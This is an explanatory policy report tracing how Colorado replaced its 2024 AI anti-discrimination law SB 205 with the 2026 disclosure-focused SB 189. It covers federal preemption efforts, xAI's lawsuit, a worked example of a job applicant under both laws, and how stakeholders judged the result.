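Weiser agreed with Polis about the goal. In a late 2025 letter to congressional leaders, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he said federal law should override state law in most areas of AI, if it was "robust and protective" and let state attorneys general enforce it. He repeated Polis's warning about a patchwork and complained about the costs SB 205 imposed on employers. But he wanted the states to keep their powers until that law existed.

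Hickenlooper, the senior Democrat on the Senate's consumer protection and technology subcommittee, said it was "well past time" for Congress to set national standards. In May, Bennet's office said only that he was monitoring the federal debate. By December, he wanted a bipartisan federal law and said states had to be free to write their own "until then" (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws*, 2025). Polis had wanted states to hold off on their own AI laws during that period.

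### Trump's executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption of state AI laws into the annual defense bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general objected in a letter described in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Congress did not pass the measure, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

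The order required the US attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to part of their federal broadband money. The order used Colorado's law, SB 205, as its example. KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* quotes the order's claim that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differential treatment or impact on protected groups. SB 205 did not require companies to falsify anything, but a cautious company might have adjusted its program's scores to reduce a disparity, and the administration may have had this in mind.

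Titone responded that "an executive order is not law," and she was right that the order could not repeal SB 205. Its force came from the lawsuits and the threat to funding. Weiser promised to challenge the order in court, and Bennet called it "a dangerous overreach of power."

Polis's office did not immediately answer KUNC, but he gave Axios a statement the following week. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported that he had "initially" supported a federal moratorium and still backed a national framework, but was encouraged that Colorado could get its law right with a new bill in 2026. Axios did not report that he had withdrawn his support for a moratorium, but by then it had failed in Congress and he was working on a state law.

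### The narrower proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

Polis addressed the question that May at a Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce event, soon after signing SB 189. Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026) reports that he told business leaders that "Colorado is a state, and we don't set national policies," and that it was hard for a small or mid-sized state to assert itself in a way that "cuts us off from opportunity." He added that Colorado could certainly adopt rules that California, Texas or New York already had. This position was milder than his office's in 2025, since he was now advising Colorado to follow larger states rather than asking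 Washington to stop states from regulating AI.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that came closer to what Polis had described. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and this preemption would have expired after three years. States could still have regulated how companies use AI, so Colorado could have kept rules for the Denver employer. The draft also imposed federal duties on the largest developers, which the 2025 moratorium did not.

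Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling." He meant that states could no longer add protections where Congress had set weak ones.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption further in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers covering transparency about those risks, outside audits or incident reports. The bill preserves general laws and state rules for companies that use AI, so a law about hiring software would survive. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in committee.

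Trahan has since moved further toward the critics' position. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption," which would let state laws more protective than the federal one stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies would have one national minimum but could still face different state rules above it, so this would only partly solve the patchwork problem Polis had complained about since 2024.

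On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules can override a law like SB 205 where the two conflict, even if Congress never expressly said so. Colorado had already replaced SB 205 by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

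The nation's governors have mostly settled on dividing AI regulation between the federal government and the states. On November 22, a bipartisan council of the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the council's four leaders, who do not include Polis, urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. Like Polis, the council wants to avoid duplication and conflict between federal and state rules, but its plan does not ask states to stop regulating while Congress decides.

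As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members to want stricter AI rules than Trump would sign. Polis leaves office in January because of term limits.

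## What replaced the law in 2026, and how did consumer groups judge it?

After the August 2025 session delayed the law again, Polis moved the negotiations out of the legislature. In October he appointed his second working group on the law in two years, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025). The group met in private, and its disputes mostly set companies against unions and civil rights advocates. Its members included Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; the Colorado Technology Association; and Roger Gose, a school district technology director who represented school executives. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist, and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project acted as go-betweens.

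Burrows said in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours. The August deal had collapsed over a plan that could have made a developer or deployer pay for the other's mistakes. The working group instead proposed that each answer for its own share of the fault. It also dropped SB 205's compliance and reporting requirements, which Burrows called a huge win.

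Pressure to settle had grown in February, when the data company Palantir decided to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Gazette reported that a departing technology company, presumably Palantir, had named the AI law as a concern, though that does not show that the law caused the move.

On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the AI policy group had agreed unanimously. Titone was more cautious, noting "many caveats to their 'yes' votes" in Colorado Public Radio's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). The Colorado Technology Association, for example, said it based its yes vote on "targeted revisions." Rodriguez wanted to ensure that people would learn about a decision and have a chance to correct it.

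### The xAI lawsuit

Before legislators had passed a bill, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9. It made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It mainly argued that SB 205 forced developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that Colorado was banning some discrimination while approving other discrimination, because the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination made an exception for systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

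The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on April 24, and the judge agreed the same day. Weiser did not oppose the request. He would probably have lost if he had, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join equal protection cases that it certifies as important. The department argued that companies would adjust their software by race and sex to avoid liability, a practice it called "demographic-conscious use of AI."

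Weiser also agreed not to enforce SB 205 for the time being. On April 27 a magistrate judge made that agreement an order. It bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on an injunction, which xAI had not yet requested. Weiser gave up little, since legislators were about to replace the law, but the order protects every company and also covers any replacement passed in the same session.

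Legislators were therefore choosing between a new law and an old one that nobody could enforce for now. SB 189 went through the Capitol in eight days, passing the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, the first bill he signed after the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026).

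### What SB 189 changed

SB 189 removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also dropped the term "algorithmic discrimination." Existing civil rights law still applies to companies that use AI, but SB 189 does not require them to check their software for bias before using it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is mostly a disclosure law. It regulates "automated decision-making technology," meaning software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output about people. Its duties apply when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The list of consequential decisions is close to SB 205's but leaves out legal services. The law also drops SB 205's requirement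 to tell people when they are dealing with AI, although a separate 2026 law, the Chatbot Safety Act, imposes a similar duty on chatbot operators.

The new law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It has no exemption for small companies, but this changes little for them because every deployer now owes people roughly what small deployers owed under SB 205.

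The exemptions now depend on the industry:

- Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.
- Colorado health care providers, and other organizations under the federal health privacy law, mostly owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technology. They owe more if software helps decide who gets financial assistance.
- The law's disclosure duties do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

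Insurers and health care providers still have to follow the law when they hire. Lenders and schools can use notices and procedures they already have under federal law, although a lender's notice must also contain what SB 189 requires.

SB 189 also settled the liability dispute. If someone sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law over a decision, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law voids contract terms that make one company cover the other's liability for discrimination. Without that rule, a large developer could have used its standard contract to shift its share of the liability to the deployer.

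Most of SB 189, including the repeal of the old duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the text does not separately cancel SB 205's start date of June 30, 2026. The Colorado Sun and EPIC both describe the bill as delaying the law until January, and the April court order ruled out enforcement in the meantime.

### One applicant under both laws

Suppose a woman applies for a job with the Denver employer, which has more than 50 employees. Its program scores 200 applicants and ranks her near the bottom, partly because she spent three years out of work raising children. A recruiter interviews the top 20 and rejects everyone else.

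| Stage | SB 205 | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | The employer assesses the program for discrimination every year. The software maker explains how it tested for bias. | Neither company has to test for bias. The software maker describes the program's intended uses, training data and known limitations. |
| Before the decision | The employer tells her it is using AI. | The employer tells her it is using the program. A prominent posting or link is enough. |
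| After the rejection | The employer gives the main reasons, the program's contribution and the data it used. | Within 30 days, the employer describes the decision and the program's role. She can ask for the program's name, its maker and the types and sources of data. |
| Wrong data | She can correct it. | She can correct facts, but not scores, predictions or opinions. |
| Appeal | She can appeal, to a person where technically feasible. | She can ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable." |
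| If a company breaks these rules | Only the attorney general can act. | Only the attorney general can act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. |
| If the program discriminated | She can sue under existing civil rights law. The software maker must report discrimination it discovers to the attorney general. | She can sue under existing civil rights law, and the court divides fault between the two companies. |

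The right to correct data would not help her, because the gap in her résumé is real, but human review might. Under SB 189, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and cannot default to the program's output. But the employer could argue that reviewing 180 rejections is not commercially reasonable. Under SB 205, it would have had more trouble arguing that having a person read her application was technically infeasible.

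Her larger problem is that she cannot tell whether the program generally ranks mothers low. SB 205 required the employer to look for that pattern, though it did not entitle her to see the employer's assessment. Under SB 189, the pattern might become known only if she or someone else sues.

### How unions and consumer groups judged it

The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of unions and consumer groups, called SB 189 "a good first step." Its spokeswoman, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, was encouraged that there was now "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination. The liability section supports her view, since it expressly provides that developers can be liable under state anti-discrimination law.

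The AFL-CIO had been less positive a few days earlier, while legislators could still amend the bill. Its executive director, Dennis Dougherty, told a House committee, "This may be the best we can do right now," according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. He said the bill did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states. The federation regretted the loss of the discrimination analyses and asked sponsors to remove the 60-day period for fixing violations, which it said would stop the state from holding bad actors accountable.

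That objection is partly right, because a company that is merely careless has little to fear from a first violation until the 60-day provision expires in 2030. But the attorney general can skip the 60 days if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the working group had proposed a longer period of 90 days.

EPIC was more critical than the coalition. It emphasized the safety and testing requirements that legislators had removed, and added that many of the industries likely to use these systems were exempt. Its point about exemptions is strongest in health care, which the law lists as a covered field even though it exempts most organizations that provide care. EPIC and the coalition agree on most of the facts, but EPIC compared SB 189 with SB 205 as written. The coalition's members had watched SB 205 get delayed for two years, and treated the new law as a starting point. The ACLU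 of Colorado and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also supported the bill.

Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for SB 189 but told the House it did "nowhere near enough." He thought some regulation was better than none, a reasonable view given that a court order had already suspended enforcement of SB 205. He mainly wanted a private right of action, which would let people sue companies themselves.

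The budget supports his case. SB 189 gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it needs less than half of one additional employee. Weiser warned in 2025 that policing so many deployers would be difficult, and an office with so little extra staff will have to ignore many violations. Opponents of private suits worry that they would punish companies for small mistakes in their notices. Furman counted the absence of a new right to sue among the best parts of the March plan, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

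Industry groups were pleased overall. Kim Brown Wilmsen, who chairs the Colorado Technology Association's board, called the bill "more workable than 205." Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who usually opposes regulation, said industry leaders "can live with this."

### Polis's objections from 2024

Polis had backed the plan since March, praising its provisions for advance notice, corrections and human review. SB 189 addressed most of the objections he had raised in his signing letter.

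Polis had complained that SB 205 regulated results "regardless of intent." That complaint no longer applies to Colorado's AI law, because SB 189 has no discrimination standard of its own. But SB 189 did not limit liability to intentional discrimination, so an applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim wherever existing law allows one.

SB 189 removes most of the "complex compliance regime." On paper, it also removes most of the expense to the state that Polis complained about in 2025, since it appropriates only $46,190. Until the law takes effect, it is impossible to judge whether the change helps innovation.

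Polis's objection to a patchwork of state laws still applies, because a company hiring in both Colorado and California will need to follow two sets of rules. In their June 2024 letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to keep Colorado's law consistent with forthcoming rules in other states, but California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as SB 189, differ from it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's law covers the Denver employer's program because its ranking influences the decision, but a California employer could avoid that state's rules if a trained person properly reviewed each ranking and had the authority to change the result. California businesses that are covered generally have to offer either a way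 to opt out or a human appeal, with exceptions for some hiring tools.

Rodriguez was proud that Colorado was "still the only state in the country to pass this legislation," a prospect that had worried Polis in 2024.

### The rules and the next governor

SB 189 leaves the attorney general to define several of its most important phrases in rules he must adopt by January 1, 2027. A rejected applicant's rights depend heavily on those rules. Weiser's office published a draft on August 11, revised it on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Byte Back reported that the August draft covered when software "materially influences" a decision, what a company must tell people after an adverse decision, and what counts as meaningful human review.

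Business groups want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind the office later, a fair point, particularly as Weiser is about to leave.

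EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility," according to EPIC.

The xAI case could delay enforcement for longer than the Chamber has requested. As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to file one, and the attorney general cannot act on violations of SB 189 that occur up to 14 days after the court rules. Companies will have to comply from January 1, but for some time nobody will be able to penalize them for violations.

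xAI's case is weaker than it was in April. EPIC thinks SB 189 may have made some or all of the claims moot, since legislators removed many of the provisions that xAI attacked, including the exception for diversity. SB 189 also excludes chatbots that their makers do not market for consequential decisions, if the terms of use forbid using them that way, so xAI could probably keep Grok outside the law. It might still argue that the remaining disclosure duties compel speech. If it drops the case, the restriction on enforcement would presumably end too.

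Weiser defeated the Republican Victor Marx in the election for governor on November 3, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Phil Weiser wins election for governor in Colorado* (2026). He will succeed Polis in January, and a new attorney general will enforce the rules Weiser's office wrote. SB 189 adopted half of what Weiser had suggested in 2025. It requires deployers to disclose their use of AI but does not require developers to assess its impact. Mabrey has promised to propose stronger protections in 2027, and Weiser will have to decide whether to sign them if they pass the legislature.
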